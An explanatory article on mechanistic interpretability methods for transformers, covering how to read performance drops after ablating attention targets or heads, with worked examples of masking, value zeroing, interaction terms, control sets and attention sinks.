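# How to read a large performance drop after ablating one attention target in a transformer

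## What an ablation shows and what a large drop can mean

In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of a trained neural network, or replaces that part's output with a stand-in value, and runs the network again on the same inputs. The drop is the intact network's score minus its score after the ablation. Ablation is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Much of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

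Attention weights show which words a transformer draws on at each step, and for some years researchers took a heavy weight as a sign of importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how experiments contradicted that assumption. Removing heavily weighted words often changed little, while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes caused severe failures. Researchers therefore turned to ablation, but its results also need interpreting. If disabling one part lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 30%, the whole task may depend on that part, but at least three other explanations fit the same drop.

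### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at position $t$ and layer $l$ as

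$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l, \qquad a_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}(z_{\le t}^{l-1}), \qquad m_t^l = \mathrm{MLP}(z_t^{l-1}).$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. As the subscripts show, attention takes input from every position up to $t$, while the MLP takes input only from position $t$. Only attention therefore moves information between tokens, so any information the last position's vector holds about an earlier token arrived through attention, in one step or several.

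An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the head compares that position's query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of each position $s$ up to $t$, and mixes the values $v_s$ accordingly:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head output at } t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s .$$

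The softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix. The keys and queries therefore determine how much a head attends to each position, while the values determine what information it takes from there. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

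### Cutting a target, a head or a connection

Researchers use the word "ablation" for interventions on different parts of a transformer. An attention target is a token, or a span of tokens, whose keys and values are used by later tokens. Ablating the target stops all later tokens from attending to it, in every head, usually over a stated range of layers. The target's own vector still updates, but no information from it reaches other positions in those layers. Ablating a head instead removes everything that head would have carried from any token, while the other heads can still attend to the same tokens.

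Cutting a connection is an even narrower ablation. For example, it might stop only the last token from reading the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) made this cut in models that take images as well as text. It reports that in early layers, the tokens between the question and the last token copy the question's content into their own vectors, which the last token can still read. The cut therefore measures the effect of the last token reading the question directly, which is the paper's quantity of interest, but gives little information about the token's total access to the question.

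The difference can be large. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), preventing only the answer token from attending to one word of the question left 98.0% of the model's next answers unchanged. Preventing all later tokens from attending to that word left 66.4% unchanged. Blocking their attention to the neighbouring word instead changed nothing, so the drop came from losing access to that particular word.

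A connection can also join two heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching for this case. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, but only along chosen paths, such as the one into a later head's query. The first head's other effects stay the same.

Wang and colleagues built the technique to study indirect object identification (IOI), which has since become the standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit of the right name is higher by 3.56 on average (the logit difference). Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, act at the last position, where they attend to the earlier names and copy the one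 they attend to most into the output. Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and the S-Inhibition heads use that signal to steer the name movers' queries away from "John", so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary".

### Four readings of a large drop

Take again the fall from 90% to 30%, and suppose that each question offers four choices, so that guessing scores 25%.

The ablated part may be a bottleneck, meaning that every route carrying the needed information passes through it. Some architectures guarantee bottlenecks. In older translation transformers, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. The decoder can access the source only through a dedicated set of attention layers, so removing all of them cuts it off from the source. Ordinary language models have few guaranteed bottlenecks, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and earlier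 information can flow past it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component in such a model can be bypassed this way. One ablation cannot establish whether the trained model sends anything useful through the bypass.

A large drop can also mean that the ablated part is the strongest of several partly redundant routes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines the heads that push a model's answer towards a fact learned in training when an image contradicts it. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads contribute to this effect, and of the examples whose answer changes when all 21 are ablated, 85.5% do not change when any single head is ablated. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounts for 60.3% of the group's effect. Ablating only that head would produce a large effect, which a researcher could easily mistake for the whole mechanism.

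A chain of components can produce the same drop for a different reason. If one component depends on another's output, ablating either disables both, so the drop doesn't show that the ablated one is more important than the other. The IOI heads include such a chain. Wang and colleagues altered the information about the position of the first "John" in the output of the heads that detect the repetition. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered that information in the S-Inhibition heads, which come one step later in the chain.

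A large drop may also mean that the intervention broke the model. Later layers learned to work with activations in a certain range, and removing a target can push activations outside that range. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced outputs with an average output rather than zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and setting outputs to zero gave noisy results in practice. Masking an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although its content hardly matters, carries a similar risk.

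These readings can overlap. For example, a head can be one link in the stronger of two routes, and ablating it can also disrupt the rest of the model.

### Full and partial redundancy

If the rest of the network still works properly, a large drop is evidence against full redundancy. Two routes are fully redundant when either one alone can support the behaviour at full strength. If the ablated route had such a substitute, accuracy would have stayed near 90%.

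The same evidence is compatible with partial redundancy. A weaker route may answer some questions and fail on others, and in the example accuracy is still 5 points above guessing. Even a fall to the guessing rate of 25% would not rule out a weaker route, because accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest logit. A route can raise the right answer's logit but leave it below a rival's, so accuracy doesn't change. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, removing single heads narrowed the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits even where no single removal changed the answer.

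A small drop can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating what a component does in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to supply the name, an effect called self-repair.

### Removing two parts together

One drop cannot separate these cases, but a second component and a joint removal often can. Write $D(A)$ for the drop from removing $A$, $D(B)$ for the drop from removing $B$, and $D(A \text{ and } B)$ for the drop from removing both. The interaction is

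$$I = D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

The table gives four invented cases, in accuracy points, for the model that starts at 90%.

| Arrangement | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant routes | 2 | 3 | 60 | +55 |
| Chain | 60 | 60 | 60 | −60 |
| Independent contributions | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Strong route with a partial substitute | 35 | 5 | 62 | +22 |

Once $A$ is gone, removing $B$ lowers performance by a further $D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A)$, which equals $D(B) + I$. So $I$ is the amount that removing $A$ first adds to the drop from removing $B$. With redundant routes, that drop rises from 3 points to 58. In the chain, it falls from 60 points to zero, because removing $A$ has already disabled $B$.

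The last row shows the case that is easiest to miss with a single ablation. Removing $A$ lowers accuracy from 90% to 55%, which looks like heavy dependence, and removing $B$ alone lowers it by a negligible 5 points. But once $A$ is gone, removing $B$ lowers accuracy by another 27 points, nearly all of the model's remaining margin over chance. $B$ is therefore a backup for $A$, even though $A$ matters a great deal.

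*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three patterns as logic gates. An OR gate works if either input is present, an AND gate needs both, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. Ablating two inputs that a later component needs together causes the same drops as ablating two links in series, so a negative $I$ shows dependence but not which part feeds which.

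Both positive and negative interactions occur in real circuits. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) define the interaction in the same way in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their runs on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, which is a positive interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired the S-Inhibition heads with the heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. All 36 pairs had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503 in logit difference, though the dependence is very slight at the weak end of that range.

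The sign of $I$ alone can still mislead. Suppose a model scores 65 points above guessing, which is the metric's floor, and removing either of two unrelated parts lowers the score by 40. Removing both cannot lower it by 80, so $I$ is negative even though the parts are unrelated. Harmful components cause a subtler problem. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers", heads that push against the right name, and they depend on the S-Inhibition heads to do this. Removing one S-Inhibition head cut the harm from one negative name mover from 1.25 to 0.62. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a positive interaction in all eight such pairs, even though one head in each pair depends on the other.

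Two links that depend on each other completely can also have an $I$ of 0 if another route can replace them. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains, either of which is enough on its own. Removing one or two links from the first chain doesn't change performance, because the second chain still works.

Labels also vary between papers. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a transformer that classifies particle jets, uses the same subtraction but interprets negative values as redundancy, on the grounds that the two damages overlap. For one pair of heads, the separate drops add up to 2.24 and the joint drop is 0.73. Removing at least one of those heads alone must therefore cause a larger drop than removing both, so neither head is standing in for the other in the sense of the table's first row. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), on medical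 language models, uses the term the same way. Comparing the two separate drops with the joint drop is safer than relying on the label.

### What the first pruning studies found

In 2019, two groups asked how many heads a translation model needs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed one head at a time from an English-to-French model. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads changed the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) by a statistically significant amount when removed individually, and half of those removals raised it. Most layers worked about as well with one head as with sixteen. The largest exception was the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.05.

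Michel and colleagues called most heads redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because their single-head results did not predict the loss from removing many heads together. The changes in BLEU from removing each of the 96 encoder heads individually add up to a gain of about 2.6. Removing 80% of those heads together lowered the score by about 6, to around 30.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the adjacent word or to a verb's subject, were the last to go. But they kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the surviving heads could adapt. The result therefore shows how few heads can suffice after retraining, not how much performance drops when the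 weights stay fixed.

Later work suggests that removable heads are not simply idle, though one theoretical account, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), leaves room for surplus heads. In its simplified model, the number of heads that can be removed is roughly the number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted an adjustable gate to every head in Llama 3 models, ten times from different random seeds, to see which heads a task needed. Across tasks, 84% of heads helped or hurt in at least one fit, but on syntax questions fewer than 2% helped in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. Whether a given head is dispensable then depends on which others remain. There was less redundancy on mathematics, where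 between 18% and 38% of heads, depending on the model, helped in every fit.

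## Cutting the intended connection and measuring the drop

The calculations above assume that each ablation removed the intended part and that the score can reflect its removal. Either assumption can fail without an error message. A misplaced ablation still lowers some scores and produces a ranking of heads that may look reasonable.

### Three ways to remove one token

Consider one head updating one position, with three tokens to attend to. The attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, each value is a single number instead of a vector: 10, 2 and 4. The head's output is the weighted sum,

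$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 7.0.$$

Suppose the first token is the attention target. To mask it, the researcher sets its comparison score to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the softmax gives the target no weight. The other two weights must still add up to 1, so both grow by a factor of $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$, to 0.75 and 0.25. The output falls to 2.5.

A researcher can also set the target's weight to zero after the softmax. The other weights are then not rescaled, so they add up to only 0.4, and the output is 1.0. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that the two procedures differ only in the rescaling. Dividing 1.0 by 0.4 gives the masked output of 2.5.

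Value replacement keeps all the attention weights the same and changes the target's value. Changing it from 10 to 5 gives an output of 4.0.

| Intervention | Weights | Values | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 10, 2, 4 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Masking before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 10, 2, 4 | 2.5 | −4.5 |
| Zeroing the weight after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 10, 2, 4 | 1.0 | −6.0 |
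| Replacing the value with 5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 5, 2, 4 | 4.0 | −3.0 |

The three procedures are more alike than they look. Write $a$ for the target's weight, $v$ for its value, and $\bar v$ for the average of the other values, weighted by the attention each receives. The intact output is $av + (1-a)\bar v$. Masking leaves $\bar v$, which equals $a\bar v + (1-a)\bar v$. For that head, then, masking the target is the same as replacing its value with the average of the others. Every row of the table fits one formula,

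$$\text{change in output} = a\,(v' - v),$$

where the stand-in $v'$ is 2.5 for masking, 0 for zeroing and 5 for the replacement. None of these interventions simply takes the target away, and the choice of stand-in affects how much unrelated damage the ablation does.

The formula also shows that no method always changes the output the least. In the example, zeroing changes the output more than masking. If the target's value were 0 instead of 10, zeroing would change nothing, while masking would still multiply everything else by 2.5. Attention sinks come close to this case because they often have a large weight and a small value.

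For a given attending position, setting the target's value vector to zero gives the same output as setting the attention weight to zero. But each head computes only one value vector per token, so zeroing it affects every position that attends to the target, including the target itself. A weight belongs to a single pair of positions, so a researcher can zero it for the last token only.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing to measure how much one token contributes to another's vector. The method zeroes the token's value vector but leaves the queries and keys intact, so the attention weights in that layer don't change. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the weights on other tokens. The paper tested the method on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, using sentences in which one cue word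 settles the grammar. For example, in "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", the plural noun requires "these" rather than "this". Value zeroing showed that BERT used the cue word, while raw attention weights identified the cue less well than random scores did.

### One token, three results

The conclusion can depend on the method. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, applied all three methods to the same token in $\pi_{0.5}$, a transformer that controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction into 50 movements at a time. Its input begins with a marker token that receives a lot of attention and has a small value vector.

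Zheng and colleagues compared the resulting movements with those of an unedited run that started from the same observation and the same random noise. Zeroing the marker's value changed the movements by a median of 0.238, masking the marker changed them by 0.036, and replacing its value with the one from another observation changed them by 0.003. For comparison, two unedited runs with different noise differ by about 0.33.

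The replacement result helps explain why the token seems unimportant under masking alone but essential under zeroing alone. The robot's movements depend on the token having its usual value, but that value is nearly the same whatever the robot sees, so it carries little information about the scene. A large change isn't necessarily harmful, either. Zeroing raised the robot's successes from 107 to 140 out of 250 attempts at simulated household tasks, while masking raised them to 116 and replacement left them at 107. Zheng and colleagues don't identify the cause of the improvement and claim it only for this version of the model.

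The immediate size of an intervention also doesn't predict its final effect. On average, masking disturbed the attention layers' output about 1.9 times as much as zeroing did, but changed the final movements much less. Later layers and later steps of the computation evidently processed the two disturbances differently. A researcher therefore has to measure the drop at the model's output and can't infer it from how much attention the ablation removed.

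### Attention knockout

Masking became a standard tool for tracing information after *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how models recall facts. The paper calls the method attention knockout, inspired by the way geneticists disable a gene to learn what it does. For example, to complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the model has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation that the other words express.

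Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to chosen tokens, in every head, over a window of neighbouring layers. They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. They concluded that the last position receives information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

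The size of the window of blocked layers matters because information can still pass through the layers left open. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J to reduce it. When they blocked the relation words in only one layer of GPT-2, the prediction hardly changed. Larger windows produced larger drops, which they attribute to the model no longer processing its input properly. A drop from a wide window therefore includes this broader disturbance as well as the loss of the target's information. Narrowing the window can miss information that crosses in other layers. Even a wide window can miss information if relay tokens copied it before the window began.

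Blocking the last position's attention to the first token of the text also inflated the drop in these experiments, because it hurt the prediction whatever that token was. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. Up to a third of the 60% drop therefore seems to come from blocking the first token. The proportion was larger for the relation words. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking them lowered the probability by about 20% when the first token was also blocked, and by less than 5% when it wasn't.

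Value zeroing and knockout both stop the target's content from reaching the attending position, and Geva and colleagues remark that they have the same blocking effect. But drops from the two methods are not interchangeable, since the worked example gives 1.0 for one and 2.5 for the other.

A complete description of a knockout states which positions lose access, to which tokens, and in which layers. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies how irrelevant images mislead vision-language models. One condition hides the irrelevant images from every position outside them, and another hides them only from the text after the last image. Both apply in layers 9 to 17 while the model processes the prompt. The attention target is the same in both conditions, but in the second, other images can still attend to the irrelevant ones.

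Geva and colleagues call the attending position the source and the attended token the target, while *Back to the Question* reverses the terms. When comparing knockouts from different papers, it is safer to check which position supplies the query and which supplies the key.

### How a head ablation can miss its head

Removing one head sounds like the easier operation, since the head has a number and a fixed place in the network. The difficulty lies in the last step of the attention layer. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers per position. The layer joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_O$ from the formula for a head's output. If $o_h$ is head $h$'s part of the list and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of the matrix that multiplies it, then

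$$\text{layer output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_h\, W_O^{(h)} .$$

Setting $o_h$ to zero removes exactly one term. After the multiplication, though, every head can contribute to each of the 768 numbers, so no block of them belongs to a single head.

For example, in an invented layer with two heads, the heads output 3 and 5, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, so the layer outputs (8, −2). Removing head 1 before the multiplication gives (5, −5), which is head 2's contribution alone. Zeroing the first number after the multiplication gives (0, −2), which deletes part of head 2's contribution and keeps part of head 1's.

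Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing ablation code for GPT-2 small. The code placed a hook, a function that intercepts the network's activations as it runs, on the output of the whole attention block. This is a natural way to write the ablation, and it runs without errors. To see how much the mistake mattered, Huang measured the effect of "removing" each of the model's 144 heads with the faulty hook and again with a correct one.

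In this simple copying task, the model saw four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the faulty and correct effects was only 0.057, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relation. The two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common, but nobody could have noticed the problem from the faulty list alone. Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap between the lists.

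Huang tests the hook before trusting any result, checking that it zeroes only the chosen head's 64 numbers and that the model's original output returns once the hook is removed.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out that in newer architectures, a head's output size need not equal the residual stream width divided by the number of heads, so code that assumes they are equal can cut in the wrong place. Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Zeroing a shared value vector affects every head in the group, but zeroing one head's output before the output projection still isolates that head.

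A description of the ablation also needs to specify which positions it covers. The same paper removes a head's output at every position, because output at an earlier token can affect the answer through later layers. Removing it only at the last position measures a narrower effect.

### When the score cannot fall

Even when the ablation is correct, the score has to be able to change in response. On Huang's two tasks, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the 200 copying prompts right and 0.0% of 200 addition problems with numbers up to 20.

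No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0.0%, so even a destructive one appears harmless. When accuracy is near 100%, it can fall, but only if another word becomes more probable than the right one. Log-probability avoids both problems. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, measured in nats, and it can always go lower. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%, and −7.44 nats on addition, or about 0.06%.

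The copying figure shows that accuracy can miss large changes in probability. The model typically gives the right word a probability below 50%, but it is nearly always right because no other word gets a higher probability. An ablation that cut the right word's probability from 44% to 22% would lower its log-probability by 0.69 nats, but accuracy wouldn't change if every other word stayed below 22%.

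The earlier fall from 90% to 30% leaves accuracy just above guessing, so it can't fall much further. To look for a backup, a researcher would need a score that can still drop measurably.

Log-probability falls whenever the model becomes less certain in general, even if the ablation has nothing to do with the task. The logit difference that Wang and colleagues used for IOI is less affected, because a change that shifts both names' logits equally cancels out. But it requires a specific wrong answer to compare against, which many tasks don't have.

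### Testing the heads on separate data

If a researcher ablates 144 heads and reports the five largest drops, those drops will tend to be larger than the heads' true effects, because some heads made the top five partly by chance. The standard remedy is to choose the heads on one set of examples and measure the drops on another.

Huang chose the top five heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on the other 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was very stable between the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the new prompts, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang split the data only once, so it is unknown whether another split would have produced the same five heads.

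Removing almost any head might do some harm, so the effect of 0.412 nats still has to be compared with a baseline. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 sets matched the chosen heads layer by layer and averaged 0.051 nats. The matching matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, and removing anything that early might affect all later processing. No set of either kind reached 0.412 nats, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

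Poorly matched control heads can spoil such a test. Huang built each control set by replacing every chosen head with a different head from the same layer, and never used a replacement twice within a set. Otherwise, one unusual head could appear several times in a control set, or a chosen head could end up in its own control set.

Huang removed the five heads one at a time, and each figure is the average of those five removals. The results show that each head tends to matter while the others are present, but they don't show whether the heads duplicate one another.

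It also does not show that the heads serve copying in particular. To test that, Huang measured how much removing them affected the addition problems and subtracted this from the effect on copying. Removing the heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as for copying, which left a difference of 0.139 nats. Among random sets, 7.8% showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078).

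This suggestive result didn't hold up in a rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), though the overall effect on copying again exceeded both sets of controls. On DistilGPT2, the heads did appear specific to copying, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports a real and repeatable effect on copying, but not the claim that these are copying heads.

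Addition may also be a weak comparison. GPT-2 small can't do these sums even without the ablation, so the ablation can't disrupt that ability. A second task that the model does well would show more clearly whether the damage is general.

### Controls of equal size

Any knockout changes the computation, whatever the target contains, because it removes some attention weight and increases the rest in every head and layer of the window. A 60-point drop could come from this disturbance or from losing the target's information. Masking a neighbouring token in the same layers, for the same attending positions, helps distinguish the two. If that causes a 55-point drop, the target's content explains little of the original drop, but if it causes a 1-point drop, the content probably explains most of it.

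*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) applies the same logic to multiple-choice questions. It blocks ten kinds of connection, one at a time, over windows of four layers. One knockout stops an answer option's marker from attending to that option's name, and another stops it from attending to the other options. Each knockout can then serve as a control for the rest.

Two ablations that remove the same number of tokens can cause disturbances of different sizes. In the worked example, masking the first token multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5 and lowers the output from 7.0 to 2.5. Masking the third token, which has a weight of only 0.1, multiplies the remaining weights by 1.11 and moves the output from 7.0 to 7.3. A neighbour that receives little attention is therefore too weak a control for a target that receives a lot. A better control has a similar total weight. Alternatively, the researcher can report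 both weights so that readers can judge the match.

When ablating heads, the usual control is to ablate an equal number of other heads from the same layers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* identified 16 heads that carry the location of the requested item to the position where the model answers. Blocking these heads' attention to the text left 7.8% of answers unchanged, compared with 99.8% when the same number of random heads in the same layers were blocked.

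Measuring loss on ordinary text as well can make such a comparison more informative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four heads from a model's first layer lowered accuracy on the task of interest from 0.843 to 0.151, while removing four others from the same layer gave an accuracy of 0.847. Loss on ordinary text, where higher is worse, rose from 1.706 to 1.823 in the first case and to 1.802 in the second. The two removals did similar harm to general language modelling, but only the first sharply reduced task accuracy, so general damage is a poor explanation for the large drop.

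One random control set is often not enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined heads that earlier work had selected because they attend to relevant parts of an image. In one test, they forced 100 heads to attend to a chosen region and scored how far the answer followed. Random sets of 100 heads, matched by layer, scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Compared with a single random set, as in the earlier studies, the same selected heads could look impressive or useless depending on which set was drawn. None of the 12 selections Kadir and Sonntag tried did better than its random sets.

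Blocking the heads' attention to the image gave a clearer result. It lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 for the two strongest selections and by almost nothing for random sets. With only 20 random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, which is too weak when testing 12 selections. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for these two selections, and both caused a larger drop than any of the 250.

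A control score must be able to drop, just as the main score must. Kadir and Sonntag first repeated the test with images that didn't show the right answer, intending to subtract any general damage. The drop was close to zero, perhaps because the model had no useful image information to lose. They then added questions that the model could answer from the text alone. Performance on these questions fell by 0.23 to 0.78 when groups of heads chosen to cause general damage lost access to the text, so this control could reveal damage. When the same groups lost access to the image instead, they scored at most 0.010 on the comparison, against 0.112 for the selected heads.

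The robot study shows that a control can match in size and still differ in another respect. Besides the marker token, Zheng and colleagues examined the first and last of the 50 movement tokens, which receive somewhat more attention than the others. Replacing the values of these two tokens with values from another observation lowered the success rate by 3.6 points, while the same replacement on the third and fourth tokens lowered it by 28.4 points. The size of the edit doesn't explain the gap, because when the first and last tokens were given values from two other observations, the executed movements changed more than they had with the third and fourth tokens, yet the success rate fell by only 7.2 and 3.2 points.

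But the robot carries out only the first five movements before planning again, so it makes the movements controlled by the third and fourth tokens but never the one controlled by the last. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of whether the robot uses its movement. Replacing two inner tokens whose movements the robot never makes would separate these effects, but Zheng and colleagues did not run that test.

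## Drops caused by the intervention rather than by lost information

A matched control can show that an ablation does general damage, but not why. One possible cause is that the ablation pushes activations outside the range that later layers can handle. The output can then collapse even if the removed part carried no information about the task. The best-known example involves the first token of a text.

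### Why heads attend to a token they hardly use

In many language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In Llama-2-7B, they saw the pattern in every head above the bottom two layers.

Their explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Even when no token matches the query well, the weight has to go somewhere. If one token has a value vector close to zero, the head can place nearly all its weight there and write almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

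Suppose a head places 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose value is 0, and the remaining 0.06 and 0.04 on two tokens with values 10 and 5. Its output is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Masking the sink multiplies the other weights by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so they become 0.6 and 0.4, and the output rises to 8. With 0.99 on the sink, the factor would be 100.

Removing the whole head would change its output by only 0.8, while masking the sink changes it by 7.2. One researcher could therefore remove the head and find that it hardly matters, while another could mask the sink and find that the head's main attention target is vital. Both measurements would be correct, but the performance drop from masking would occur because the head's output had grown to ten times its usual size. Masking a token in every head and layer does this to many heads at once.

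### Dropping, keeping and replacing the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues ran into the problem when running models on very long texts. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and a simple way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. Deleting a token from the cache has the same effect as masking it for all later tokens, in every head and layer. Predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were deleted.

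They measured the collapse in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. These are the results for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent tokens | 5158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
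| 4 line breaks and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Together, the three rows show that the model needs some token in the opening positions but hardly needs the original ones. Line breaks in those positions carry none of the opening's content, yet they restore nearly all of the performance. Dropping the original tokens lowers log-probability by about 6.9 nats per token, while replacing them with line breaks lowers it by about 0.04. Without the third row, the drop could be misread as evidence that the book's opening words are essential for predicting text tens of thousands of tokens later.

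The collapse is much larger in some models than in others. In a second test on other books, dropping the first tokens instead of keeping four raised perplexity from 9.59 to 3359.95 in Llama-2-7B, from 14.99 to 460.29 in MPT-7B, and only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B. A researcher therefore can't estimate the damage in one model from the damage in another.

Xiao and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch, one of them with the same learnable placeholder token at the start of every training text. That model's perplexity was 18.01 when the cache held the placeholder and 1235 when it didn't. Because the placeholder comes first and is always the same, its keys and values are identical in every text. They can't carry information about any particular text, so the whole increase comes from the intervention.

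Another of these models used a modified softmax whose weights can add up to less than 1. It still needed several of the first tokens to reach its best perplexity, which suggests that surplus attention isn't the only cause of sinks.

### How a sink forms and what it does

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to particular weights. GPT-2 adds a fixed, learned vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Multiplying out the comparison between a query and a key gives several terms, one of which is

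$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K),$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at the attended position $j$ and $W_K$ is the key matrix. This term doesn't depend on which token is attending, so a large $\Delta_j$ attracts attention to position $j$ from everywhere.

The term is unusually large for position 1. GPT-2 adds a learned position encoding to each token's vector, and the first layer's MLP turns the encoding for position 1 into a vector with huge values in a few coordinates. Other researchers call such values massive activations. The key matrix maps these coordinates onto the direction of the query bias, so nearly every head in the deeper layers gives position 1 a high score.

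To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues intervened on each part and measured how strongly tokens in the second half of each text attended to the first position. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens from film reviews, mathematics problems and code.

| Intervention | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
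| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Disconnect three massive coordinates from the keys | 0.367 |
| Disconnect three random coordinates from the keys | 0.563 |

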